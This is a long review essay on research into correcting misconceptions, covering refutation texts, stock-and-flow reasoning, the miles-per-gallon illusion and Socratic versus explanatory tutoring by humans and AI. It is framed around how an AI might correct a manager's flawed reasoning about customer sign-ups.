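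Some careful experiments have found no benefit from adding a refutation to an explanation. Versteeg and colleagues gave 161 first-year medical students four questions about blood flow and pressure, and counted an answer as correct only if the student also picked the right reason for it. About half then read explanations of the answers, and the rest read the same explanations with a refutation added. On a second set of similar questions, scores rose by 22.5 percentage points with the refutation and 22.8 without it. Yazbec and colleagues registered their plan in advance and had 157 students read both kinds of text, on topics that included inflation and the gambler's fallacy. The type of text did not directly affect how much students improved.

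The medical students may have needed the refutation less because the first set of questions had already made them think of their own misconceptions. The wrong reasons offered as choices described common mistakes, so an ordinary explanation may have been enough to show the students where they had gone wrong. An AI's user may be in a similar position. The manager has just written out the 20% argument and doesn't need reminding of it, but may still need to hear which step is wrong.

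A writer also has to guess what readers believe, whereas an AI can respond to what the user wrote. Danielson and colleagues left out studies with interactive teaching, so we can't tell from their averages whether a conversation with an AI works better than a page of text.

### Do the gains last?

Ferrero, Konstantinidis and Vadillo had working teachers read refutations of popular myths about education. The teachers' belief in the myths fell immediately afterwards, but the effect had disappeared within a month. The refutations also didn't change whether the teachers intended to use methods based on the myths.

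Ferrero, Konstantinidis and Vadillo (2020), in *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students*, repeated the experiment with 64 trainee teachers, whose opinions they thought might be less fixed. Each trainee read refutations of six myths and nothing about another three. Belief in the refuted myths fell at first, but after 30 days it had returned to about its original level. It was still lower than belief in the myths the texts hadn't covered, so some benefit remained. Again, the researchers found no reliable sign that the texts had changed which methods the trainees intended to use.

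What the trainees encountered after reading the texts may have weakened the texts' effect. When asked, they reported in about a quarter of their answers that they had since received information contradicting what they had read. A manager who looks at sign-up figures every week and hears colleagues worry about them could similarly drift back to the old rule. The finding on intentions also suggests that a manager might agree that the base will grow and still cut the support team because sign-ups are down 20%.

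Schroeder and Kucera's results seem to contradict these experiments, since the benefit of refutation was no smaller in studies with later tests.

| Time between reading and test | Comparisons | Advantage of refutation (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 17 | 0.39 |
| 2 days to 1 week | 11 | 0.38 |
| 8 days to 1 month | 13 | 0.43 |
| More than 1 month | 2 | 0.56 |

But the two kinds of study measure different things. Schroeder and Kucera compare people who read a refutation with people who read an ordinary text. If the refutation group's average score falls from 80 to 60 and the other group's from 70 to 50, both have forgotten a lot, but the refutation group is still ten points ahead. Ferrero and colleagues measured how far belief in the wrong idea returned, without comparing refutations with ordinary explanations. A refutation can therefore remain better than an ordinary explanation while the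 benefit of both fades. Schroeder and Kucera's figures for delays of more than a month also come from only two comparisons.

The subject may also matter. Ferrero and colleagues mention an earlier study of trainee teachers in which a refutation about projectile motion still had an effect after two months. They suggest that people may accept a correction about physics more readily than one about education.

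A correction might also work better if it helps people connect the new idea to something familiar. Skopeliti and colleagues gave their trainees one of four texts about teaching students to manage their own learning. Each text either refuted common beliefs or only explained the recommended approach, with or without an analogy. The refutation with an analogy reduced contradictions in the trainees' beliefs the most. However, the trainees answered the questionnaire straight after reading, so the study can't show whether the improvement lasted.

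### Physics videos that included the wrong answer

Misconceptions seem riskier to include in a video than in a text, because viewers can't easily glance back to check which idea was right. People can also handle only a limited amount of new information at once, and a wrong idea uses up some of their attention. Many researchers who study educational videos therefore recommend cutting everything that isn't essential.

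Muller, Bewes and colleagues, in *Saying the wrong thing*, tested this advice in 2008 on first-year physics students in Sydney. Each student watched one of four videos about Newton's first and second laws, chosen at random:

- a short, clear lecture
- the same lecture with extra material that was interesting but not on the test
- the same lecture with common misconceptions stated and refuted
- a conversation in which a student voiced those misconceptions and a tutor helped to resolve them

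All four gave the same correct information and used the same examples, such as a book pushed across a table at constant speed. The push and the friction on the book are equal, and a stronger push would make the book speed up. Many people think the push must be stronger than the friction, or the book would stop.

Students answered the same 26 multiple-choice questions before and after watching. The video directly stated the answers to 12, and the other 14 required students to apply the laws to new situations. Compared with the short lecture, the refutation improved learning by 0.79 SD and the conversation by 0.83 SD. Both also did better than the lecture with extra material, which was as long as the conversation, so the additional viewing time can't explain the result. Students who knew least at the start gained most, and the misconceptions didn't harm those who already knew a lot.

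These effects are about twice the average in the meta-analyses. One likely reason is that researchers have studied misconceptions about motion for decades, so Muller and colleagues could include the ones their students were most likely to hold. An AI replying to an unusual argument would have less research to draw on. Viewers of the conversation also watched someone else being confused and then corrected, without having to answer questions themselves as they would with a tutor.

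Muller and colleagues analysed only 364 of their 678 students. They removed those who dropped out, skipped part of the video, watched more than one or rushed the test, and those with nearly perfect scores at the start. If less interested students were more likely to give up on the longer videos, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. Students also took the second test straight after watching, so the results don't show whether their gains lasted any longer than those of the trainee teachers.

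### Confidence can rise without a correction

The video experiment's effects are differences in test scores, and confidence doesn't always follow scores. Versteeg and colleagues measured both, asking medical students to rate how sure they were of each answer from 1 to 5. Average confidence rose from 3.10 to 3.52 among those who read refutations and from 3.23 to 3.58 among those who read ordinary explanations. These increases were partly justified, because both groups also gave more correct answers.

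However, students who were still wrong after reading were no less confident than before. Average confidence in wrong answers rose from 2.92 to 3.11 with refutations and barely changed without them, from 3.13 to 3.14. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers did widen, so students became better at telling the two apart, but refutation widened it no more than ordinary explanation did.

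Confident mistakes were also harder to correct. On the second test, students who had read refutations corrected 61% of the wrong answers they had been unsure about and 36% of those they had been confident about. For students who had read ordinary explanations, the figures were 66% and 40%. Versteeg and colleagues had expected the opposite, which other psychologists have found and call the hypercorrection effect. In their account, people who are sure of a wrong answer are more surprised to learn the truth, so they pay more attention to it.

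## What repairs a wrong quantitative mechanism?

The manager who expected a 20% fall in sign-ups to shrink the customer base made a mistake that is common even among people with years of mathematical training. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave 173 graduate students, most of them at MIT, a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for 30 minutes. All the students had taken calculus.

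| Question | Correct minute | Students who got it right |
|---|---|---|
| When did the most people enter? | 4 | 96% |
| When did the most people leave? | 21 | 95% |
| When were the most people in the store? | 13 | 44% |
| When were the fewest people in the store? | 30 | 31% |

The last two questions can be answered without arithmetic. The graph shows more people entering than leaving until minute 13, so the store keeps filling until then. After that it loses about twice as many people as it had gained, so it is emptiest at the end.

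The most common mistake was to pick the minute when the number of people in the store was changing fastest. Twenty-nine percent said the store was fullest at minute 8, when it was gaining people fastest, and 30 percent said it was emptiest at minute 17, when it was losing them fastest. Others thought the graph didn't contain the answer.

### Do people really lack the mechanism?

Cronin and colleagues tested several simpler explanations. The students could read the graph, since nearly all got the first two questions right. Other students did no better with a table or a written list of figures, or with 12 minutes of data instead of 30. Motivation didn't seem to be the problem either. Some students could leave an hour-long session as soon as they had answered everything correctly, but on their first attempt only 16% knew when the store was fullest, compared with 19% of students without that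 incentive.

When the same graph showed water entering and leaving a bathtub, only 3 of 13 students worked out when the tub was fullest. A bathtub is the standard example of a total with an inflow and an outflow, so if people only needed a reminder of something they already knew, one would expect this familiar setting to help a lot. The group was too small to reveal a smaller improvement.

Knowing the subject doesn't reliably help. Brunstein, Gonzalez and Kanter (2010), in *Effects of domain experience in the stock–flow failure*, gave medical students the same graph with different labels. When it showed people in a store, 69% knew when the total was highest, compared with 33% when it showed fluid entering a patient through a drip and leaving as urine.

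In the simplest of Cronin and colleagues' experiments, a store started empty, and every minute ten people entered and five left. The 37 students had to write down how many people were inside after each of the first five minutes. Eighteen got this wrong, and most of them wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. They had subtracted correctly but hadn't added the result to the people already there. None of the eighteen could then say when a second store was fullest, whereas about half of the others could. An AI that asks the manager to work through a few months of sign-ups and cancellations should therefore check that the manager is carrying the total forward.

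### A rule that copies the shape of the flow

People who lack the mechanism often assume that a total rises and falls in step with what flows into it, which Cronin and colleagues call the correlation heuristic. Another 282 students saw graphs of people entering and leaving a store and drew a graph of the number inside. Of these students, 46% drew it wrong, and 71% of the wrong drawings copied the shape of the line for people entering or of the difference between people entering and leaving.

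The manager's version of this rule ignores cancellations. Far more of the students chose the minute with the biggest net gain than the minute when most people came in, so they usually accounted for people leaving. A correction could therefore move the manager from one wrong rule to another. If an AI explains only that cancellations must be subtracted, the manager may notice that the monthly gain has halved, from 200 to 100, and wrongly conclude that the customer base has passed its peak.

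Having the right figures doesn't prevent the mistake. *Risk communication on climate* describes an experiment in which people learned that humanity was emitting carbon dioxide about twice as fast as natural processes were removing it, but 84% still drew paths that broke the rules of accumulation. Nearly two-thirds thought the amount in the atmosphere could level off while emissions stayed above removal, which is like expecting a bath to stop filling while the tap runs faster than the drain.

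Experience can also reinforce the heuristic, because it sometimes works. If the net flow grows exponentially, as e^(gt), the total grows as e^(gt)/g, which has the same shape. Cronin and colleagues point out that the US deficit and the national debt rose together for half a century. Someone watching both would have had little reason to doubt that they move in step, but the debt keeps rising even when the deficit falls.

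### What does "wrong, try again" teach?

The simplest repair is to tell people which answers are wrong and let them try again. In the experiment with the hour-long session, 32 students took their answers to the experimenter, who marked the wrong ones and gave no other help before they went back to the same graph. Brunstein and colleagues report that performance on the questions about the total improved from 20% to 83% by the ninth attempt.

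The 20% seems to come from the wrong group. Students who received feedback averaged 14% on their first attempt, while 20% is the average for the students who received none. The 83% is correct, but it counts everyone who had found the answer on any attempt so far.

| Attempt | Had found when the store was fullest | Had found when it was emptiest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 13% |
| 2 | 28% | 25% |
| 3 | 56% | 50% |
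| 5 | 69% | 72% |
| 7 | 81% | 84% |
| 9 | 81% | 84% |

A running count like this rises even if nobody learns anything. On each of the first two attempts, about 15% of the students who had not yet found the fullest minute found it. If that rate had stayed the same, 77% of students (1 − 0.85⁹) would have found it by the ninth attempt.

The students did improve faster than that on the third attempt, so some of them may have worked out the mechanism. Others may have tried one prominent point on the graph after another. The experimenters never gave them a new graph, so the results can't show how many had learned a rule they could use again. About a sixth never found the correct answers, and many students couldn't believe that their first answers were wrong.

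An AI would learn even less about the manager from this kind of feedback. A customer base can only grow, shrink or stay the same, so a manager who hears that "shrink" is wrong has a good chance of guessing correctly next time.

### Do analogies help?

Gonzalez and Wong (2011), in *Understanding stocks and flows through analogy*, had people study one problem about a water tank and another about a bank account, and write down what the two had in common. The instructions explained when each total was rising or falling and gave the answers. People then tried the department store problem.

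In the first experiment, with 63 people, the method seemed to work. Some practised on totals that, like the number of people in the store, rose at first and then fell below their starting level. Of this group, 66% later knew when the store was fullest, compared with 42% of those who had practised on totals that behaved differently.

However, only people whose practice graphs also looked like the store's benefited. They scored 75%, while people who practised on the same pattern in a different-looking graph scored 50%, about the same as those who practised on other patterns. The look-alike graphs were practically the department store graph with new labels, so anyone who practised on them had in effect already read the answers. Gonzalez and Wong themselves suspect that practice explains the result.

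A follow-up experiment used 83 people and more varied practice problems. Practising on the right pattern made almost no difference overall (64% against 61%), but it did seem to help those who most need it, the 25 people who had drawn the totals wrongly during practice. Eight of the 12 who had seen the right pattern found when the store was fullest, compared with 3 of the 13 who hadn't. However, half of those 12 had again practised on the department store's own graph, and nobody tested whether the benefit lasted.

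Debt seems a promising analogy, since most people know what it means to spend more than they earn. In the original climate problem, people had to draw future carbon emissions that would make the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere level off. Emissions have to fall until they match removal, but many people drew them rising, a mistake attributed to the correlation heuristic. Newell, Kary and colleagues reported in *Managing our Debt* that presenting the problem in terms of spending, earnings and debt reduced use of the heuristic by 44%.

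Kary, Hawkins and colleagues (2017), in *A Bayesian latent mixture model approach to assessing performance in stock-flow reasoning*, found the same pattern among 202 students but suggested a different reason for it. People may simply think that debt is bad and spending should fall, and so draw a falling line without considering when spending will meet earnings. Another experiment, which used savings instead of debt, also suggested that the debt version had improved people's answers by coincidence, without changing how they understood totals and flows.

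An AI that compares the customer base to a bank balance should therefore follow up with a question the user can't answer from feelings about money, such as how many sign-ups would keep the base steady if cancellations rose to 350.

### A course changed the rule

Teaching has the best evidence of changing how people reason about totals. In *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?*, Sterman tested students on a half-term MIT course that included two 80-minute classes, some reading and one assignment on totals and flows. In the ninth class, 167 students did the drawing task for the first time, and 25% got it wrong, compared with 46% of the previous year's students, who had done it on the first day of the course. Of all students, 13% copied the shape of a flow, compared with 33% the year before.

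These results are more convincing than those for repeated attempts, because the students couldn't have remembered the answers. Students in the two years also had similar backgrounds, although Sterman didn't assign them at random. But the test came soon after the assignment, in the same classroom, where students would have expected a question about flows. On the hardest graphs, 41% were still wrong. Sterman didn't test whether the students kept the skill or could use it outside the course.

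Earlier studies of such courses had mixed results. Pala and Vennix, whose work Sterman reviews, found that students improved on the department store task, but those students had already done it once before the course. Another group did worse on a manufacturing problem after a full semester of teaching.

### Changing the numbers to suit the rule

A manager with a question about sign-ups won't take a half-term course to answer it. A quicker repair is to present the numbers so that the rule the person already uses gives the right answer. Fuel economy is the best-studied example.

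The gallons of fuel a car uses equal the miles driven divided by its miles per gallon (mpg), so over 10,000 miles, switching cars saves 10,000 × (1/old mpg − 1/new mpg) gallons. Americans measure fuel economy in mpg, and many mistakenly assume that equal increases in mpg save equal amounts of fuel.

| Change of car | Increase in mpg | Gallons saved over 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 mpg | 10 | 500 |
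| 25 to 50 mpg | 25 | 200 |
| 16 to 20 mpg | 4 | 125 |
| 34 to 50 mpg | 16 | 94 |

Thinking in percentages doesn't solve the problem, since the first two changes both double the mpg. When 77 college students ranked five changes of car by how much fuel they would save, 60% ranked by the increase in mpg, 10% by the percentage increase and 1% by the actual saving. This mistake is known as the miles-per-gallon illusion. Nearly 40% of transport specialists also got a question of this kind wrong in a University of California study, according to Streetsblog's *The big trouble with miles per gallon* (2010).

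In another experiment, people chose which half of a town's fleet to replace. Upgrading 100 cars from 15 to 19 mpg would save about 14,000 gallons a year, and upgrading the other 100 from 34 to 44 mpg about 6,700. Only 25% chose the plan that saved more when they saw the figures in mpg, but 64% did when they also saw them in gallons per 100 miles.

The new figures help because the old rule, that a bigger difference means a bigger saving, is correct for gallons per 100 miles. People could choose the right plan without learning why the rule fails for mpg, and the researchers didn't ask them to go back to mpg afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that people chose better, but gives little reason to think they had a better mental model.

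People make a related mistake with averages. In an example from Gamliel (2015), one car gets 11 mpg in the city and 24 on the highway, and another gets 14 and 19. The first has the higher simple average, 17.5 against 16.5. But over equal distances in the city and on the highway, the first car gets about 15 mpg and the second about 16. People chose the less efficient car in about 70% of such cases. Giving the figures in gallons per mile reduced the error but didn't eliminate it, and helped only people who understood the new measure. So even a repair meant to correct the answer may require some understanding.

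People might keep more of the benefit if they learned to restate problems for themselves. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes an experiment that compared probability training using percentages (1% of women) with training using frequencies (10 in every 1,000 women). People who trained with frequencies reasoned better, forgot less and did better on new problems. An AI could similarly teach a driver to divide 100 by the mpg, instead of doing the conversion for them.

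Whether the repair is worth the time depends on how much the mistake costs. *The Welfare Effects of Misperceived Product Costs* estimates that the miles-per-gallon illusion costs buyers less than $4 per new vehicle.

### Growth that compounds

Exponential growth bias is a different structural mistake. It is the tendency to underestimate growth by a constant percentage, often by assuming that the same amount is added each time. Suppose a firm has 10,000 customers and grows by 10% a month. Someone who assumes it gains 1,000 customers every month will expect 46,000 after three years, but the firm will have about 309,000.

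Doubling times make the calculation easier. At 10% a month, the customer base doubles about every seven months, or roughly five times in three years. Five doublings turn 10,000 customers into 320,000, close to the exact figure.

Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele tested describing growth by doubling times in an experiment about epidemics, published in December 2020. Most people greatly underestimated how many infections could be avoided by slowing the spread of a disease, but they did better with doubling times than with growth rates. When they were asked how much time slowing the spread would gain, the typical answer was correct. As with fuel economy, a better description improved the answers, but that doesn't mean people would do better with the next growth rate they saw.

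Warning people about the bias can also change their estimates. In experiments that Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran in March 2020, Americans who were instructed to avoid the bias gave higher estimates of how fast the coronavirus would spread, and supported social distancing more. But people can raise an estimate just because they have learned that they tend to guess too low. To test whether they understand compounding, a researcher would need to include some quantities that grow by a constant amount and see whether people raise those estimates too.

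### Does explaining the mechanism change knowledge or attitudes?

Michael Ranney and Dav Clark tested direct explanations of how global warming works in seven experiments published in 2016. They found that almost no Americans knew the mechanism. Sunlight warms the Earth, the Earth gives off the energy as infrared light, and greenhouse gases absorb some of that light, which slows the energy's escape. Teaching people this for 2 to 45 minutes lastingly improved their knowledge of the mechanism and made both liberals and conservatives more likely to accept that global warming is happening.

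The change in attitude is weak evidence of understanding. In another of the experiments, people saw seven relevant statistics instead of an explanation, and their acceptance also rose. Misleading statistics lowered it. People seem to have adjusted their attitudes to whatever information they received, much as a manager who defers to the AI would adjust a forecast to match the AI's.

The gain in knowledge is better evidence that the explanations did something more. But someone who can describe how greenhouse gases trap heat may still believe that atmospheric carbon dioxide will level off as soon as emissions stop growing. The greenhouse effect and accumulation are separate mechanisms, and a person needs to understand both to predict what a cut in emissions will do.

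## Do people learn more from being told or from being questioned?

An AI that sees the mistake in the manager's argument could explain it or ask questions until the manager finds it. The second approach, guiding a learner with questions while withholding the answer, is called Socratic tutoring.

Either approach can fail. The manager might skim an explanation without thinking about it, or get stuck on a question and give up. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who developed computer tutors for school mathematics, called this problem the assistance dilemma. A tutor has to keep deciding whether to give or withhold help, and nobody has found a general rule for how much is enough.

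### When do students learn from a human tutor?

In *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?*, VanLehn, Siler and colleagues (2003) analysed about 125 hours of conversation between two experienced physics tutors and 42 university students. Each student solved five problems with a tutor's help and took the same test before and after. Its questions covered separate principles, such as that a taut string pulls on whatever is at the end of it. If a student missed a principle on the first test, the researchers could see what happened when it came up in the tutoring and whether the student used it on the second test.

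| When the principle came up | Cases | Student used it on the second test |
|---|---|---|
| Student got stuck, made an error or was unsure | 62 | 53% |
| Tutor applied it for the student | 14 | 21% |
| Student applied it correctly without hesitating | 19 | 11% |

Students who applied a principle correctly hardly ever knew it later. In most of these cases, the problem's wording strongly hinted at the right step, so the students could take it without knowing why it was right.

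The tutors' explanations seemed to matter much less than whether the student had got stuck. The researchers examined five principles closely and found a link between explanations and learning for only two. Students more often learned which way a slowing object accelerates (opposite to its motion) if the tutor stated the general rule. They more often learned an equation about motion if the tutor told them why their own version was wrong, but less often if the tutor derived the right version mathematically. According to *What Makes a Tutorial Event Effective?*, an earlier paper on the same sessions, too much help can prevent learning.

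These are only correlations. Tutors may have stepped in most often for students who were struggling badly and would have learned little anyway. Even so, VanLehn and colleagues sensibly suggest that tutors first let students get stuck, then prompt them to find the right step and explain it, and give an explanation only if the students try and fail.

By this standard, the manager isn't stuck yet, because they still believe the 20% argument. An AI would first have to show them that something is wrong.

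### What happens if tutors stop explaining?

In *Learning from human tutoring* (2001), Chi, Siler and colleagues had eleven tutors each help a pupil of about 13 study a text on blood circulation. The tutors made an average of 327 explanatory statements per session. A week later, each tutored a different pupil. This time the researchers told them to avoid explaining or saying whether answers were right, and to use prompts such as "Could you explain or put this in your own words?" instead. The tutors' explanations fell to an average of seven per session, and the pupils said nearly twice as much as the first group.

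Pupils learned about as much when their tutors did not explain. Seven of these eleven pupils ended with the correct mental model, in which blood flows in two loops instead of one, compared with eight of the eleven whose tutors explained. The two groups also scored similarly on the written test, even though the explaining tutors had given away the answers to some of its questions. Both kinds of session took about 1.8 hours.

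With only eleven pupils in each group, Chi and colleagues could easily have missed a real difference. They also didn't assign pupils to the two kinds of tutoring at random, and the tutors had more experience by the second session. The pupils could also find the facts without the tutor because they had the text in front of them, whereas a manager talking to an AI may have nothing else to consult.

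Human explanations may also be easy to improve on. Chi had earlier studied one of the physics students and found seven misconceptions, only two of which the student corrected. On one problem, the student showed signs of confusion six times, and the tutor ignored five of them, preferring to continue a planned lesson on drawing forces. An explanation that addressed the student's actual mistake might have worked better.

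VanLehn and five colleagues (2007) cite several studies in which physics students who typed longer messages to their tutors learned more, though keen students may both write more and learn more. To test whether conversation itself helps, they ran experiments in which students covered the same physics either by reading or by talking to a human or computer tutor. Conversation had a clear advantage when beginners studied material written for more advanced students, but reading worked about as well when the material suited the students' level.

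### Does it help to try the problem first?

Trying a problem could make people readier to learn from an explanation, because they find out what they don't know. Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur combined 53 studies comparing students who tried a problem before a lesson on how to solve it with students who had the lesson first. On average, those who tried the problem first did 0.36 standard deviations better. But children aged about 7 to 11 tended to do better with the lesson first. All the students got a lesson, so the result supports delaying an explanation, not leaving it out.

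Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark criticize teaching with little guidance. They argue that a beginner who is searching for a solution has little attention left to learn from the search. Sweller and others have run experiments in which children learned more when the explanation came first, especially if the problem had many parts to consider together. On this view, a beginner who is questioned may just end up with several questions they can't answer instead of one.

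In an early experiment on AI explanations, reported in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had people practise school mathematics with different kinds of help and then answer similar questions alone. People learned more from an AI's explanations than from seeing only the correct answers, and those who had tried the problems first benefited most. Even explanations with wrong final answers led to more learning than correct answers alone, though less than correct explanations did.

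### Four replies to the same mistake

To test the three replies, Asher and colleagues recruited 400 US adults who had failed to write an equation for a fence along a river. A farmer has 200 feet of fencing for a rectangular field with sides x and y, and the side along the river needs no fence. The correct equation is x + 2y = 200.

Everyone then tried three practice problems. In one, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one of the sides of length x has a 10-foot gate that needs no fencing. Without the gate, the yard would need 2x + 2y feet. The gate saves 10 feet, so the equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

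One participant wrote x + 2y = 500, as if the gate replaced a whole side. If y is 100, this makes x 300 instead of the correct 155, and a 300-by-100-foot yard would need 790 feet of fencing.

Asher and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of feedback after each attempt:

- the correct equation, with no explanation
- the equation, a diagram and a general explanation that was the same for everyone
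- all of that plus, after a wrong answer, two or three sentences from an AI about the person's own mistake
- a conversation with an AI tutor, which asked questions and withheld the answer for up to six replies

The participant who had dropped a whole side was in the Socratic group. The AI asked how much fencing the yard would need without a gate, and the participant correctly wrote 2x + 2y. It then asked how the gate changed that, and the participant removed an x again, explaining that "we don't need that side". It was clear only then that the participant could work out the perimeter but thought the gate took up the entire side. The AI asked whether the gate took up the whole side or just a 10-foot section, and the participant found the right equation.

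That last question nearly gave the answer away, but the earlier ones had shown what the participant was thinking. The first equation alone could not show this, because someone might also write x + 2y = 500 after forgetting that a rectangle has four sides. An AI that had to explain the mistake straight away would have had to guess its cause.

Everyone took a test right after the practice. Three of its questions were harder versions of the practice problems, such as a fence with two gates. Another had a side missing, like the fence along the river, and the last combined several features.

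| Feedback | Minutes of practice | Harder versions of practised problems | Missing side | Combined problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 6.8 | 41% | 66% | 46% |
| General explanation | 6.8 | 48% | 64% | 41% |
| Personalised explanation | 7.3 | 42% | 60% | 36% |
| Socratic tutoring | 13.3 | 54% | 66% | 42% |

On the harder versions of the practice problems, the Socratic group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 SD) above the average of the two explanation groups. This difference was only just statistically significant (p = .048), and the Socratic group did not do reliably better on the other two test measures. But Asher and colleagues had publicly predicted that Socratic tutoring would have no benefit, so wishful analysis is unlikely to explain the result.

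All four groups did much better on the missing-side problem than they had on the river problem at the start, when the average score was 15%. The practice probably helped, but Asher and colleagues had chosen people because they got the river problem wrong. Some would have done better on a second try anyway, and we can't tell how many because every group practiced.

### Why didn't the explanations help more?

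The personalised explanations did no better than the general one, and neither reliably beat the bare answer. The second result is less certain. The group with the general explanation scored 7 points higher than the group that saw only answers, but by a rough calculation from the published figures, the true difference could be anywhere from 3 points in favour of the bare answer to 17 in favour of the explanation. The experiment was too small to settle whether explanations help, so it doesn't contradict Kumar and colleagues, who found that they did.

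The evidence against personalising explanations is better. People who got the personalised version scored about 6 points lower than those who got only the general one, and the same kind of calculation gives a range from 16 points lower to 4 points higher. Adding a refutation to a text has a benefit of roughly 0.3 SD, which would be about 11 points here, above that range. Participants may not have needed a description of their mistake because they could see their own equation next to the correct one. Those who got the personalised comments also had more to read, since they got the general explanation as well.

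The three groups that received an explanation, including the Socratic group, still rated their feedback as more helpful than the group given only the answer did, by 0.45 SD. The group with personalised explanations gave higher ratings than the group with the general one, though that difference could be due to chance, and had slightly lower test scores. An AI company that judged its product by users' ratings could easily conclude that personalised explanations teach more.

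### Was it the questions or the extra time?

Socratic tutoring took about six minutes longer than the explanations. In that time, the other groups could have attempted two or three more problems and might have learned as much as the Socratic group. Asher and colleagues didn't test this, but they predict that questioning would still be better for people with large gaps in their knowledge.

Besides answering questions, people in the Socratic group tried each problem again after a mistake, worked through it in smaller steps, and read encouraging comments on their answers. Once they had the equation, the AI explained why it was right. The experiment therefore compared explaining immediately with explaining after more attempts, and the second is close to the order that VanLehn and colleagues recommended. A program that used prewritten hints and made people try again might do just as well without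 an AI.

The AI led people to the correct answer after 131 of their 206 mistakes. People who corrected more of their mistakes also did better on the test. This fits the idea that correcting a mistake helps people learn, but more capable people would probably do better at both.

In *Practice Less, Explain More*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave 92 adults an hour each to practise calculus in different ways. One group only solved problems. A second also chose the reason for each answer from a menu, and a third wrote the reason in their own words and revised it after feedback from an AI.

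| Activity | Problems completed | Gain in test score |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems only | 58.9 | 9.4 points |
| Choosing a reason | 43.8 | 5.9 points |
| Writing a reason | 16.9 | 9.3 points |

People who wrote reasons completed less than a third as many problems as those who only solved them, but improved by the same amount. Writing reasons seems to have made up for the lost practice, but not to have improved people's ability to solve similar problems any further.

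The group that had written reasons showed one sign of better understanding. Some transfer questions asked whether a function had a well-defined slope at a point where two pieces of its graph met, but left out information needed to decide, so the right answer was "not enough information". This group scored 11.9 points higher than the problem-only group for explaining why that answer was right, but wasn't significantly more likely to choose it.

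The difference in explanations could come from practice at writing them. An AI marked the test explanations on the same scale that people had seen it use during practice, so the writing group had spent an hour learning what earned high marks. The evidence is also slightly weaker than Chen and colleagues report. They give a p-value of .030, but their other figures imply about .04.

### Help that people have to ask for

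An AI that asks good questions can help only the people who use it. Khanmigo, an AI tutor built into the practice website Khan Academy, gives pupils hints and questions instead of answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested it for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. They randomly chose whole grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial mathematics sessions, while other grades continued with their usual teaching and software.

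In a trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year compared with the other grades. Oreopoulos and Low note that practice on Khan Academy without the AI produces similar gains. Nearly every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Because pupils seldom chose to be questioned, the trial provides little evidence of how much they would have learned if they had.

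Asher and colleagues' tutor, by contrast, started a conversation after every attempt. In a larger trial in the same school district, *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 pupils to versions of a practice program called NUMI for one class period. NUMI also gave help when pupils made mistakes. Half the pupils saw a worked solution. The AI took the other half through the problem in steps, although after repeated mistakes it sometimes showed them the solution instead.

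Some pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Among these pupils, the AI raised the chance of a correct answer straight after a mistake by 8.5 percentage points. Pupils with the AI needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a correct answer, but took nearly three minutes longer. They also completed fewer questions overall.

A week later, without the AI, 40.2% of the pupils who had practised with it correctly answered a new question on the first set of problems they had practised, compared with 37.0% of pupils who had seen worked solutions. The gap is about 0.06 standard deviations and could be due to chance (p = .065). There was almost no gap on a topic they hadn't practised, which makes it a little more likely that the AI helped them learn. The AI made practically no difference among pupils who could move on whenever they liked.

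Requiring three correct answers in a row had no clear benefit by itself. Among pupils without the AI, it raised the share who achieved such a run by 29 percentage points, but these pupils did no better a week later. A run of correct answers was a poor measure of what pupils had learned, as was the 80% threshold in Benny's mathematics programme.

Unlike the pupils who ignored Khanmigo, the manager chose to write to the AI. But people who want their figures checked may not want a lesson, and could ignore the AI's questions or demand the answer. Results from participants who agreed to be taught may therefore overstate how well questioning would work with people like this.

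### How much depends on the test?

The same tutoring can look very effective on one test and only slightly effective on another. The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, tested an AI tutor with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. When pupils got a multiple-choice question wrong, one group saw a hint written for that error and the other chatted with a tutor. The Eedi website randomly selected either a human to write the tutor's messages or LearnLM, an AI trained for teaching, to draft them for a human to check.

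| Help after a mistake | Correct on the same question | Correct on any later attempt in the unit | Correct on the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| AI with human supervisor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

Pupils helped by human tutors did 26 points better than pupils given written hints when they tried the same question again, but only 4.5 points better on the next topic. The first figure mainly shows that a tutor can get a pupil to the right answer. The second is a better measure of what pupils could do alone, although the next topic built on the previous one and pupils often reached it soon after the tutoring.

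Pupils who had chatted with the AI scored 5.5 points higher on the next topic than those who had chatted with a human tutor. Given the data and the researchers' assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between −1.4 and +12.4 points (the 95% credible interval). The AI was therefore probably better, but the difference could be tiny or slightly in the human tutors' favour.

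The comparison is also between two kinds of tutor that could both ask questions, so it doesn't show whether questions work better than explanations. Human supervisors reviewed the AI's messages, approving about three-quarters with little or no change and editing or rewriting the rest. Their most common reason for changing a message was to adjust the pace, often because the AI kept asking questions after pupils had lost patience. One tutor said it asked pupils to explain an answer they had already got right when they only wanted to move on.

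Asher and colleagues found the opposite. The Socratic group was 0.39 SD less frustrated than the groups that got explanations. Their tutor confirmed a correct equation at once, explained it briefly and let the person go on. It also gave the answer to anyone who was still stuck after six replies. People may find questions less frustrating when they can tell that the questions will end.

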